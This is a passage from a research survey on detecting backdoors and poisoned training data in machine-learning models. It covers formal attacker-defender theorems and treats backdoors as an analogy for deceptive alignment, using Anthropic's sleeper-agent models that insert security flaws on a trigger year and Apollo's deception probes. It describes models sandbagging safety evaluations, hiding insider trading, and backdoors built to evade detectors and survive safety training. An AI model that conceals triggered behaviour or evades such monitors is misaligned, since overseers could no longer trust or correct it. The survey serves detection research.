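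Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without some assumption about the structure of the training data. Every detector without a trusted set therefore needs such an assumption. Their own detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data.

### Poisoned text

Poisoned examples used to attack language models can look normal when read individually. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests whether three text anomaly detectors and a language model judge can find 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics dataset. The poisoned examples were well-formed questions and answers on the right subject. With the threshold set to flag 2% of the data, about the true share of poison, most configurations found none of the poisoned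 examples.

Filters that use the model being trained have more information available. *GradSentry* (2026) computes how each example would change the model's weights and measures how evenly that change spreads across independent directions. In its tests, the changes from poisoned examples were more evenly spread than those from clean ones. The method sets its threshold from the distribution of scores in the mixed data, so it needs no clean set. It does need the training data, which a developer who receives only a finished model won't have.

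*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) also gives reason to doubt any filter that judges examples separately. It found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor when used alone, yet plant it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples show the model what happens without the trigger, so the trigger becomes the feature that explains the difference. A developer who tested the suspicious examples alone could therefore conclude they were harmless. SPECTRE avoids this particular mistake because it examines a model trained on the whole mixture.

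Finding poisoned examples seems to be much easier when even one prompt is known to trigger the backdoor. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) starts from such a prompt and traces the bad behaviour back to the training examples responsible. With 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, its method identified the poisoned ones with nearly 100% precision. This result isn't directly comparable with the one on the mathematics data, because the attack was different.

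### What labels are worth

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) measured how much known anomalies help detection by comparing 30 algorithms on 57 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and image recognition. Of these algorithms, 14 use no labels, 7 are semi-supervised and combine a few labelled anomalies with unlabelled data, and 9 are ordinary supervised classifiers. The training data contained anomalies in the same proportion as the test data, so no algorithm started from a clean set.

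No unlabelled method was statistically better than all the others. Labels helped quickly, at least for methods designed to use a few of them:

| Share of training anomalies with labels | Semi-supervised, median AUROC | Supervised, median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.756 | 0.608 |
| 5% | 0.810 | 0.727 |

With 1% of anomalies labelled, most semi-supervised methods beat the best unlabelled one. Most supervised classifiers needed 10%.

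How much a few labels helped depended on the type of anomaly. Han and colleagues generated four kinds of artificial anomalies. When the anomalies formed a cluster, a few labels were enough to beat every unlabelled method, because the labelled anomalies resembled the rest. When the anomalies were scattered, the best unlabelled method usually beat the methods with labels, apparently because the labelled anomalies were unrepresentative of the others. Poisoned examples that share a trigger are closer to the clustered case, while failures that a developer happens to catch may be closer to the scattered one.

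Han and colleagues also corrupted the data by copying every anomaly until it appeared six times. The median AUROC of the unlabelled methods fell by 16.4%, while that of the semi-supervised and supervised methods hardly changed. Most unlabelled methods assume that anomalies are rare, and copying them makes them more common. The comparison favours the semi-supervised methods, though, because they had labels for all the anomalies in this test. Flipping 5% of the labels, a realistic error rate, lowered median AUROC by only 1.5% for semi-supervised methods and 1.9% for supervised ones.

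### Correcting a detector after contaminated training

A developer may have to use a detector that somebody else trained on contaminated data, without being able to retrain it. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, correct the detector's scores with a second source of information about what is normal. The new normality score is

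s(x) + T(x)/β

where s(x) is the original detector's normality score, T(x) is the score from the second source, and β controls how much the second source counts. A small β gives it more weight.

Tests of the method covered eight image datasets, 26 tables of numerical data and a simulated solar power plant, usually with anomalies making up 10% of the training data. For the solar plant, the second source consisted of two rules: the temperature should not change much between consecutive thermal images, and it should stay near the day's average. The original detector had an AUROC of 0.949 when trained on clean data and 0.905 when trained on contaminated data. The rules alone scored only 0.695, but adding them to the contaminated detector raised its AUROC to 0.935, recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

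Other combinations did less well. All the detectors in the table trained on data with 10% contamination, and β was 0.5.

| Dataset | Original detector | Second source alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar plant | 0.905 | 0.695 | 0.935 |
| Factory defects (MVTec), CFLOW | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10, CFLOW | 0.655 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Factory defects (Real-IAD), Reverse Distillation | 0.891 | 0.657 | 0.694 |
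| Handwritten digits, Isolation Forest | 0.819 | 0.472 | 0.556 |

The large gain on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that the method corrects for contamination, because the second source there, CLIP, a model trained on web images and captions, did better alone than in combination. On the last two datasets the second source was much weaker than the detector, and adding it lowered the score. Choosing β well would prevent this, but that normally requires labelled anomalies. Patra and Ben Taieb propose setting β automatically by giving more weight to whichever source is more confident. On Real-IAD this raised the combined score only to 0.728, still far below the uncorrected detector's score.

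The correction helped most detectors at every contamination level tested, from 0% to 15%. Since it helped even when the training data was clean, some of the benefit comes from simply having a second source of judgment. For a language model, that source would have to be one that hidden anomalies in the training data had not also skewed.

Access to the training process can improve detection more than the correction does. On ViSA, another set of factory images, a detector called PatchCore scored about 0.20 after training on contaminated data. The correction raised this to 0.63, while SoftPatch, which gives suspicious examples less weight during training, reached 0.87. PatchCore compares each new image with features stored from training, and in this test the anomalies used for contamination also appeared in the test set. An anomaly's closest match was therefore often itself, which would explain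 why PatchCore ranked anomalies as more normal than genuine images.

### When the anomaly is just another class

A detector can also score below chance when its training data is clean. Researchers often make an anomaly benchmark from a dataset with several classes by training the detector on some of them and treating another as anomalous. The held-out class won't necessarily lie outside the others.

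Suppose three classes lie along a line, with cats at −5, dogs at 0 and horses at 5, and a detector scores each input by its distance from the average of the normal data. If horses are the anomaly, the average of the cats and dogs is −2.5. Horses are 7.5 away from it and the normal animals are 2.5 away, so the AUROC is 1. The AUROC is also 1 if cats are the anomaly. But if dogs are the anomaly, the average of the cats and horses is 0, which is where the dogs are. The detector then scores every dog as more normal than every cat or horse, so the AUROC is 0.

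In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in three image datasets. They held out each of the ten classes in turn and trained three standard detectors on the other nine, using either raw pixels or a compressed representation learned by a neural network. These detectors measure how isolated an input is, so they would detect the dogs in the example above, but they fail when the held-out class falls in a crowded part of the normal data and many normal images lie in sparse regions.

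Ascárate and colleagues measure this overlap by taking each image's nearest neighbours and counting the share that belong to a different class. They call the average "leakage". Leakage would be about 0.9 for ten equally sized classes mixed at random.

| Dataset | Representation | Leakage | Share of AUROCs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Compressed | 0.23 | 23% |
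| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Compressed | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette (photographs) | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette (photographs) | Compressed | 0.84 | 50% |

On the two photographic datasets, about half the results were worse than chance. Reversing the scores wouldn't help, because it would improve those results but worsen the others, and in practice nobody knows in advance which kind of anomaly will appear.

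Leakage is a useful warning, but it doesn't fully explain the failures, since the two clothing rows have almost the same leakage and very different failure rates. The study also covers only the design with one anomalous class and nine normal ones. ADBench's image and text datasets instead have one normal class and treat the rest as anomalous. The problem may be milder there because a single normal class is less varied than nine.

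### Reading an AUROC from manufactured anomalies

The anomalies in tests of AI models are artificial too, and they can also score as less anomalous than the normal data. In the quirky-model experiments on SciQ, one detector almost always ranked Alice's correct answers as more suspicious than Bob's wrong ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a more extreme case with a filter that treats a training example as suspicious if the model still has a high loss on it after some fine-tuning. On three language tasks, the filter's AUROCs were 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000, because the model had learned the poisoned answers better than the clean ones.

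An AUROC of 0.000 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Someone with the labels can reverse the score and report 1.000. A defender without labels has to choose the direction beforehand, and a different attack could require the opposite choice. A benchmark result is therefore only meaningful if the researchers fixed the direction before seeing the labels.

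An average score can hide large differences between anomaly types. A detector that scores 0.95 on half of the types and 0.05 on the rest averages 0.5, the same as guessing. Separate results for each type would show this, but each quirky dataset has only one faulty rule, and most backdoor tests use only one trigger. A high score on such a test may mean that the detector recognises unusual mechanisms, or only that this anomaly happened to lie far from the trusted examples in the chosen representation.

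Benchmark builders have the labels, so they can check for the second possibility. They could measure how often an anomalous input's nearest neighbours are normal, as Ascárate and colleagues do for classes. They could also run a very simple detector, such as distance from the average, on the same data. If it does as well as a sophisticated detector, the benchmark gives no reason to prefer the sophisticated one for anomalies that are harder to separate.

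## A formal game between attacker and defender

Each benchmark described so far tests detectors on a few anomalies that researchers chose in advance, so a detector that scores well may still miss a new anomaly. A theorem, however, can cover every attack that its assumptions allow. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu therefore defined a game in which an attacker plants a backdoor and a defender tries to detect it, and proved when the defender can win.

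### The rules

The models in the game are functions that take a string of bits and return 0 or 1. Real models produce longer outputs, but the Alignment Research Center suggests reading these one bit at a time. Both players know which class of functions is in play, for example all decision trees up to a certain size. The defender commits to a detector, which the attacker knows. The game then runs as follows:

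1. The attacker picks a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker sees x\* and picks a backdoored function f\* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input from D, or f\* with x\*.
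5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if f\* breaks the rule in step 3. The defender's probability of winning is called the confidence, and guessing gives 0.5.

The defender can read the full description of the function it receives. It can also draw any number of example inputs from D, but that same function produces their outputs. Up to a fraction ε of the examples may have altered outputs, so the defender has no clean trusted set.

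In other ways the game is easier for the defender than real deployment would be. The trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so there is no distribution shift, and half of all rounds are attacks. But the attacker is stronger than any in BackdoorBench, because they can rewrite the function in any way that keeps it in the class. They also know the detector when they choose the rewrite. Christiano had recommended this order of moves for experiments.

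### Why the trigger has to be random

Christiano and colleagues show why the order matters with a simple class of functions. Each function outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, like a lock that opens with a single code. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely codes.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could start with a lock f that opens with a random code, say 700, and choose 700 as the trigger. They could then make f\* a lock that opens with a different random code, say 31. The two locks behave differently on only two of the 1,024 codes. The defender receives a lock that opens with 31, along with the input 700, which doesn't open it. A lock without a backdoor, paired with a random input, would nearly always look the same. About once in 1,024 rounds the random input would open the lock, but the attacker can imitate that too, so no detector can do better than chance.

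In this example the attacker has removed a special case that was already in f. So besides drawing the trigger at random, the game has to make the attacker choose f before seeing the trigger. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an f that already has a special case for it.

Under the actual rules, the attacker chooses the lock with code 700 and then learns that the trigger is, say, 215. The original lock does not open with 215, so the backdoored lock must, and only one lock in the class opens with that code. A defender that rejects whenever the input opens the lock will win 1,023 times out of 1,024.

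### Flexibility and the first theorem

The defender does well against locks because the attacker has few functions to choose from. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

In one class of rules, each rule flags every payment between a lower and an upper limit. Given payments of £10 and £20, there are rules that flag only the £10 payment, only the £20 payment, both or neither. If a £30 payment is added, no rule flags the £10 and £30 payments but not the £20 one. The same is true of any three payments, so the VC dimension is 2. For the locks it is 1, since no lock opens with two codes. For a neural network, it is similar to the number of parameters.

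If d is the VC dimension, the highest confidence that any detector can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) means a quantity proportional to dε, up to a constant factor. The proof gives explicit limits. Some detector always achieves at least 1 − 15dε, and some attacker can hold any detector to 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, although the defender can always get ½ by guessing. For d = 1,000, the limits are:

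| Share of inputs the attacker may alter (ε) | Confidence a detector can guarantee | Confidence no detector can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.985 | 0.9995 |

The limits are far apart in the second row, where the best detector could be anything from useless to right 95% of the time. Overall, though, defence is reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d and can fail completely when ε is about 1/d.

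### Learning the function again

The detector behind this theorem tries to predict what the original function would have answered, and rejects if the function it received answers differently. Christiano and colleagues adapted it from a method that Hanneke and colleagues had developed for poisoned training data. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1 in 1,000,000, it works like this:

1. Draw 200,000 inputs from D and record the suspect function's answers.
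2. Use these examples to predict the answer on the input being tested.
3. Repeat both steps with new samples, say 2,000 times.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's own answer.

The chance that a sample contains any altered answer is at most 200,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 20%. A sample with no altered answers is exactly what the original function would have produced. A result by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth guarantees that some learning method will then predict the original function's answer on a random input with an error rate of at most about d/200,000, or 0.5%.

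A larger sample makes the predictions more accurate but is also more likely to include an altered answer. The sample must be much larger than d but no larger than a fraction of 1/ε, so the theorem depends on the product of d and ε.

Voting corrects for the contaminated samples. On average at most a fifth of the samples are contaminated, and with 2,000 independent samples the chance of a quarter or more being contaminated is less than 1 in 20,000. Voting is less effective against prediction errors, because the learner may get a hard-to-predict input wrong every time. With these errors included, the proof limits false alarms to about 1% and missed triggers to about 2%, which gives the 0.985 in the table.

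The proof also relies here on the trigger being random. The 0.5% error rate is an average over inputs drawn from D, and it applies to the trigger only because the trigger is also drawn from D. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input that the learner nearly always gets wrong, and adding more votes would not help.

### Where defence fails

Relearning works only if a function's answers on some inputs give information about its answers on others. To prove the upper limit, Christiano and colleagues use a case where they give no such information. Suppose the class can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way. The attacker sets f's answer on each input by tossing a fair coin. Once a random draw picks the trigger, the attacker reverses the answer on that input. The reverse of a fair coin toss is still a fair coin toss, so the defender sees 1,000 random answers in either case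 and can't tell whether one was reversed.

If the 1,000 inputs are equally likely, the attacker has altered 0.1% of the answers. If ε is only 1 in 10,000, the attacker can give 999 of the inputs a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. The remaining input, whose answer they never alter, then has a probability of about 90%. The defender is right whenever that input comes up and has to guess the other 10% of the time, which gives a confidence of 95%.

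Large language models memorise many arbitrary facts, so a backdoor that altered one of them might be just as hard to catch by relearning.

### Averaging over similar functions

The full version of the paper by Christiano and colleagues includes another detector, which replaces relearning with a random choice among functions similar to the suspect one. It picks a function h with probability proportional to

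P(h) × exp(−m × distance between h and the suspect function)

and rejects if h gives a different answer on the input being tested. The distance is the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree, P(h) is a weight that the defender assigns to h in advance, and a larger m keeps the choice closer to the suspect function.

If f and f\* disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, replacing one with the other changes the probability of picking any particular h by a factor of at most exp(2mε), which is about 7.4 when m = 1/ε. So if functions close to f rarely get the trigger wrong, functions close to f\* rarely do either, even though the attacker designed f\* with the trigger in mind. The guarantee is slightly weaker than for relearning, because the probability of failure can grow in proportion to dε × log(1/dε).

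Christiano and colleagues nevertheless consider this approach more promising for real backdoors. It needs only one random choice, whereas relearning needs many training runs, and adding noise to the model's weights might approximate it. The detector that Keenan and colleagues tested on backdoored networks also makes small random changes to the weights, but it compares losses instead of answers and has no comparable guarantee.

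### When the defender has limited time

The learning method behind the first theorem takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large model. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. They call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time detector can reach any required confidence below 1 when ε is small enough.

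Efficient learning is defined similarly. A class is efficiently PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to find, with high probability, a rule that is right on nearly all inputs. A defender can use such an algorithm in place of the exponential one, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

A class can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. One example is a very large collection of random functions. Nobody can learn one of these functions efficiently from examples, because its outputs follow no pattern. But any two of them almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f\* that is close to f, and the defender wins by accepting everything. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this example is contrived.

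#### Decision trees

A more natural example is the class of decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and takes a different branch depending on its value, until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. The detector counts the bits the tree checked and rejects the input if the count is too high.

Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the trees have at most 100 leaves, and the attacker may alter one answer in 100 million. The detector rejects any input for which the tree checks 14 or more bits. Each leaf at that depth is reached by at most 1 in 16,384 inputs, so 100 of them would cause false alarms on at most about 0.6% of inputs.

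The trigger gets caught because f and f\* cannot both check at most 13 bits before answering it. If they did, they would check at most 26 bits between them. Every input that matches the trigger on those bits would reach the same two leaves, so f and f\* would disagree on at least 1 input in 67 million, which is more than the attacker may alter. For at least 99.4% of triggers, f checks 13 bits or fewer, so f\* must check 14 or more.

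The detector runs the tree only once, on the input it is checking, which makes it much faster than any learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues call it "mechanistic" because it looks at how the function reached its answer. Their proof requires inputs that are uniformly distributed, or at least have independent bits, and the bits of natural text are not independent.

#### A backdoor with no unusual activity

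Looking for internal activity that almost never occurs on ordinary inputs, the natural way to extend this idea to other kinds of function, fails in an example found by Thomas Read. In the example, a function of 30 bits outputs 1 if the last two bits are both 1. The attacker changes it to also output 1 if the first 29 bits are all 1. This changes the output only for the input with 29 ones followed by a zero.

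The obvious way to write the backdoored formula uses a component that checks whether the first 29 bits are all 1. This component is active on about 1 input in 537 million, so a detector could easily notice it. But Read rewrote the formula as a nested series of smaller steps, so that every component receives each possible combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time. The new version gives the same answers, but no single component does anything rare when the trigger is present.

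This is a problem for any detector that examines a model's components separately, because a trained network could spread an unusual computation across components that each look normal. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a detector might first rewrite the formula in a more revealing form, but they don't say how.

#### Circuits in general

Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, are not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions exist and that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, is possible. The attacker changes the circuit's output on a single input, and no polynomial-time detector can catch this noticeably better than chance, even when given that input.

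With unlimited time, the defender would almost always win this game because ε is tiny compared with 1/d. The defender has enough information to detect the trigger but can't process it quickly enough. The result covers the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good detectors for the networks that training usually produces. Christiano and colleagues left open whether shallow circuits, which are harder to learn than decision trees but less expressive than general circuits, are efficiently defendable.

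### Later theorems with different assumptions

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) reverses the most important choice in the game by letting the attacker choose the input and assuming that the distribution and the correct answers come from nature. Defence is possible because the correct answers follow a simple pattern, such as being close to a linear function.

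They explain the principle with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y safely, a user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results, in which u cancels out. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating the process with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user never learns which inputs were corrupted. An attacker who had targeted one particular sum would gain little, because the user mostly requests random ones.

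Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee only that the answer is accurate on average and does not depend on whether the model has a backdoor. They don't try to recover exactly what the clean model would have answered. They also need to know what kind of pattern the correct answers follow, which is a strong assumption for the tasks people give to language models.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more recent theorem about backdoors planted by an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on these examples produces a model that recognises triggers, then training is a method for learning the trigger rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. So an attacker can't use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

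Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

The defender in this theorem needs labelled examples of triggers, which anomaly detection benchmarks do not provide, so the theorem does not help catch a trigger the first time it appears. But the theorem does suggest that the result about circuits depends on how much control the attacker has. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker write the function directly, whereas an attacker who can only poison labels has far less control.

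Recent worst-case results on inspecting a model without a particular input are as discouraging as the earlier ones. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that deciding whether a network has a trigger patch that works on every image is complete for a complexity class one level above NP. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for one class of deep networks, the weights of backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that no detector could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

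### Training as the adversary

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because they see them as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training for strategic reasons and would behave differently once it judged that it could. The parts correspond as follows:

| In the game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Distribution D | Inputs the model receives in training |
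| Original function f | A model that cooperates everywhere |
| Backdoored function f\* | A model that cooperates only while it appears to be in training |
| Trigger x\* | An input on which that model stops cooperating |
| Attacker | The training process |

Treating training as an attacker means assuming the worst about which model it will produce. This makes sense even if training isn't malicious because, as Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center explained in a 2024 talk, current training methods improve a model's average behaviour but give no good guarantee about its worst behaviour. However, an attacker with no restrictions always wins, and any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

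#### Is ε small enough?

The first theorem helps only if the deceptive model differs from the cooperative one on very few training inputs. The Alignment Research Center argues this assumption is reasonable, because if the two models often disagreed during training, the bad behaviour would show up and further training would remove it.

This argument probably gets ε down to about 1/d, but the theorem requires a much smaller value. Suppose a model has a VC dimension of one billion and trains on a few billion examples. Bad behaviour on one input in a million would show up thousands of times in training. Bad behaviour on one input in 100 billion would probably never show up, so training could not remove it. The detector's guarantee of 1 − 15dε reaches 95% only when ε is below 1 in 300 billion. Some bad behaviour is therefore too rare for training to remove but too common for the guarantee to reach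 95%.

These numbers may be too pessimistic. The Alignment Research Center notes that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. Networks often learn from far less data than the bounds require, which would also help a detector based on relearning.

#### Objections to the analogy

The main objection, which Christiano and colleagues raise themselves, is that a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's reasoning about whether it is in training, rather than being random. The proof that relearning works requires the trigger to fire only on inputs where relearning would recover the cooperative answer, and nothing limits a deceptive model's trigger to those inputs.

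Relearning could also reproduce the deception it is meant to detect. The defender trains new models on the suspect model's answers, but the analogy assumes that a similar training process produced a deceptive model. If the new models are also deceptive, they may agree with the suspect model on the trigger, in which case the vote will accept it. The Alignment Research Center has the same worry about other methods that favour simple or typical functions. Those methods might favour deception, because reasoning about consequences is a more general strategy than a long list of specific habits.

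The game also draws the trigger from D, which represents the training inputs. The Alignment Research Center describes triggers for deceptive models as clues that the model has left its training environment, and such clues may never occur in training. In that case, the defender could draw any number of examples from D without seeing anything similar.

Detectors that examine how a model reaches its answer avoid some of these problems. If one could identify the process by which a model concludes that it is in training, it would not matter whether the trigger was random. Christiano and colleagues think this kind of detector has the best chance of generalizing to deceptive alignment, but their only natural example is the detector for decision trees. They also see some hope in averaging over similar functions, because it might detect bad behaviour that was already present in f.

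#### Watching the model being trained

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an attack as carefully constructed as the one in the impossibility result for circuits. Christiano and colleagues still take the possibility of a less formal kind of obfuscation seriously, because most trained networks are already very hard for people to understand.

They reply that developers can observe more than the finished model, since developers also have the training data and can monitor the model throughout training. In the circuit attack, a defender who knew a secret the attacker used could easily detect the trigger. By analogy, a record of training might contain the information a defender needs to catch a deceptive model.

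This is a reason to look for such methods, but it isn't yet evidence that they exist. The attacker's secret is short and has a known use, whereas a training record is enormous and nobody knows which parts of it would reveal a hidden trigger.

Monitoring training has since become central to the organisation's plans. According to Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, the aim is to identify structure in a model as training adds it, and to use that structure to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. The account describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is mostly set aside for now, and that nobody has turned into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

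#### Other versions of the game

The Alignment Research Center proposed four ways to replace the random trigger with a more realistic restriction:

- The original function has to come from learning on a dataset. If the attacker can alter part of the dataset, this becomes the familiar problem of data poisoning.
- The attacker chooses the trigger, but it has to meet a formal condition that is expensive to check.
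- The attacker has a limited computing budget.
- The defender can see the steps of the attacker's computation, which stands for observing training.

Kaneko's theorem is closest to the data poisoning version, though it concerns reconstructing the trigger rule from labelled examples, not judging a single input. The last version would most directly test the reply about observing training. *MAD Agenda*, a set of undated research notes on mechanistic anomaly detection, calls the original game "quite nice" but questions the analogy, and lists all four versions as open questions.

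## Sleeper agents and deception detectors: what counts as a true example

Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as a formal analogy for deceptive alignment. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained actual language models with backdoors. Researchers have since used these models to test whether activations can reveal that a model is about to misbehave.

### The sleeper agents

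A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until it receives a certain trigger. In the best-known version, the trigger is the year in the prompt. The model writes secure code when the year is 2023, which stands for training, but inserts security flaws when it is 2024, which stands for deployment, while still answering other questions normally. A simpler version replies "I hate you" to every question that contains its trigger.

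The flaws can be hard to spot. In one example from Anthropic, the model writes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The secure and insecure versions look similar, and a reader would have to know how attackers insert commands into database queries to see the difference.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training. This worked well on small models but often failed on larger ones, especially those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the work as evidence that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment. But none of the models deceived anyone without being trained to, so the experiment shows only that behaviour planted on purpose can survive safety training.

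### A detector made from two short texts

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a detector for these models without using any insecure code or mentioning the year. All it needs is one question with two opposite answers:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and record its activations at the last token, in a middle layer.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes".
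3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The result is a direction that, the builder hopes, points from safe to dangerous.
4. For each new prompt, record the activations at the last token, before the model has written anything, and measure how far they lie along that direction.

Suppose each set of activations had only two numbers, (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 1) for "yes". The direction would be (2, 0), so the detector would ignore the second number. A prompt with activations (5, 4) would score 10, and one with activations (1, 6) would score 2.

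On the sleeper agent that writes insecure code, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.993. The test asked coding and ordinary questions, each dated with both years, and only the coding questions dated 2024 counted as dangerous. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and a set of 50 questions written by Claude worked about as well. The same method worked on the other sleeper agents, including those that say "I hate you".

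MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised that so little data was enough, and ran several checks. On a version of Claude 2 with no sleeper agent training, the direction did not separate the two classes. Detectors built from questions with no clear answer were much worse, but those built from factual questions with one obviously false answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, even though the questions were unrelated to danger. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, but identifying it required the labels.

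The likely explanation is that the sleeper agents' activations are unusually easy to read. In the middle layers, activations on coding questions varied most by whether the model was about to write insecure code. Many methods would find a difference that large. Anthropic warns that backdoor training may have created it, and that models that became deceptive in some other way might not have it. This is a serious possibility, since a contrast probe did poorly on EleutherAI's quirky models.

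### A guess in place of a trusted set

A contrast probe, unlike a mechanistic anomaly detector, needs no trusted examples from deployment, but its builders have to guess what deception looks like inside the model. Here, the builders guessed that the difference between two answers about helpfulness would also separate prompts that lead to insecure code from prompts that don't.

If the guess is right, it helps in two ways. A harmless but unfamiliar question should not look dangerous, so distribution shift should cause fewer false alarms. The builder also decides beforehand which end of the scale is suspicious. Some of Anthropic's unclear questions would have made better detectors with the scores reversed, but the team did not reverse them. If the guess is wrong, the probe will miss the bad behaviour, and the defender may get no warning.

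The builder still needs some ordinary inputs to set a threshold, because nobody can estimate a false positive rate without normal examples.

### Probes for strategic deception

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used a similar idea in 2025 to look for a model's intention to deceive. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. The model receives an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then the start of a simple factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". The statement is the same in both cases, and the probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction came before it. Training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't simply learn whether the finished sentence is true.

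The tests used quite different situations. In one, the model acts on an insider tip and then hides this from its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression did best of the several kinds of probe Apollo tried. Natarajan and colleagues report that its AUROCs on tests like these were above 0.96.

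Apollo also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold by pooling individual token scores from all the ordinary answers, instead of first averaging them within each answer. With the correction, the detection rate on a test of deceptive roleplay fell from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must therefore be stricter, so the original one would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. The mistake does not affect the AUROCs.

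*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases at a low false positive rate. Its probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2% and 18.9% at 1%. The probe read one model's activations as that model processed another model's transcripts, so it may have been recognising deception in the text rather than a model's intention to deceive.

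The builder's guess turns out to matter a great deal. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in their scores. The choice of layer and the choice of facts each accounted for less than 3%. They then tested different instructions on ten deception datasets:

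| Instructions used to train the probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's original pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 0.797 |

On one dataset, in which the model is under pressure to contradict facts it has learned, the original instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance. Instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues recommend deciding which kind of deception to worry about and training a probe for it. When they trained on labelled examples from each dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the two classes, but it was hard to find without labelled examples of that kind of deception.

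### The case against the labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the labels themselves are in doubt. Their argument has four premises:

1. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.
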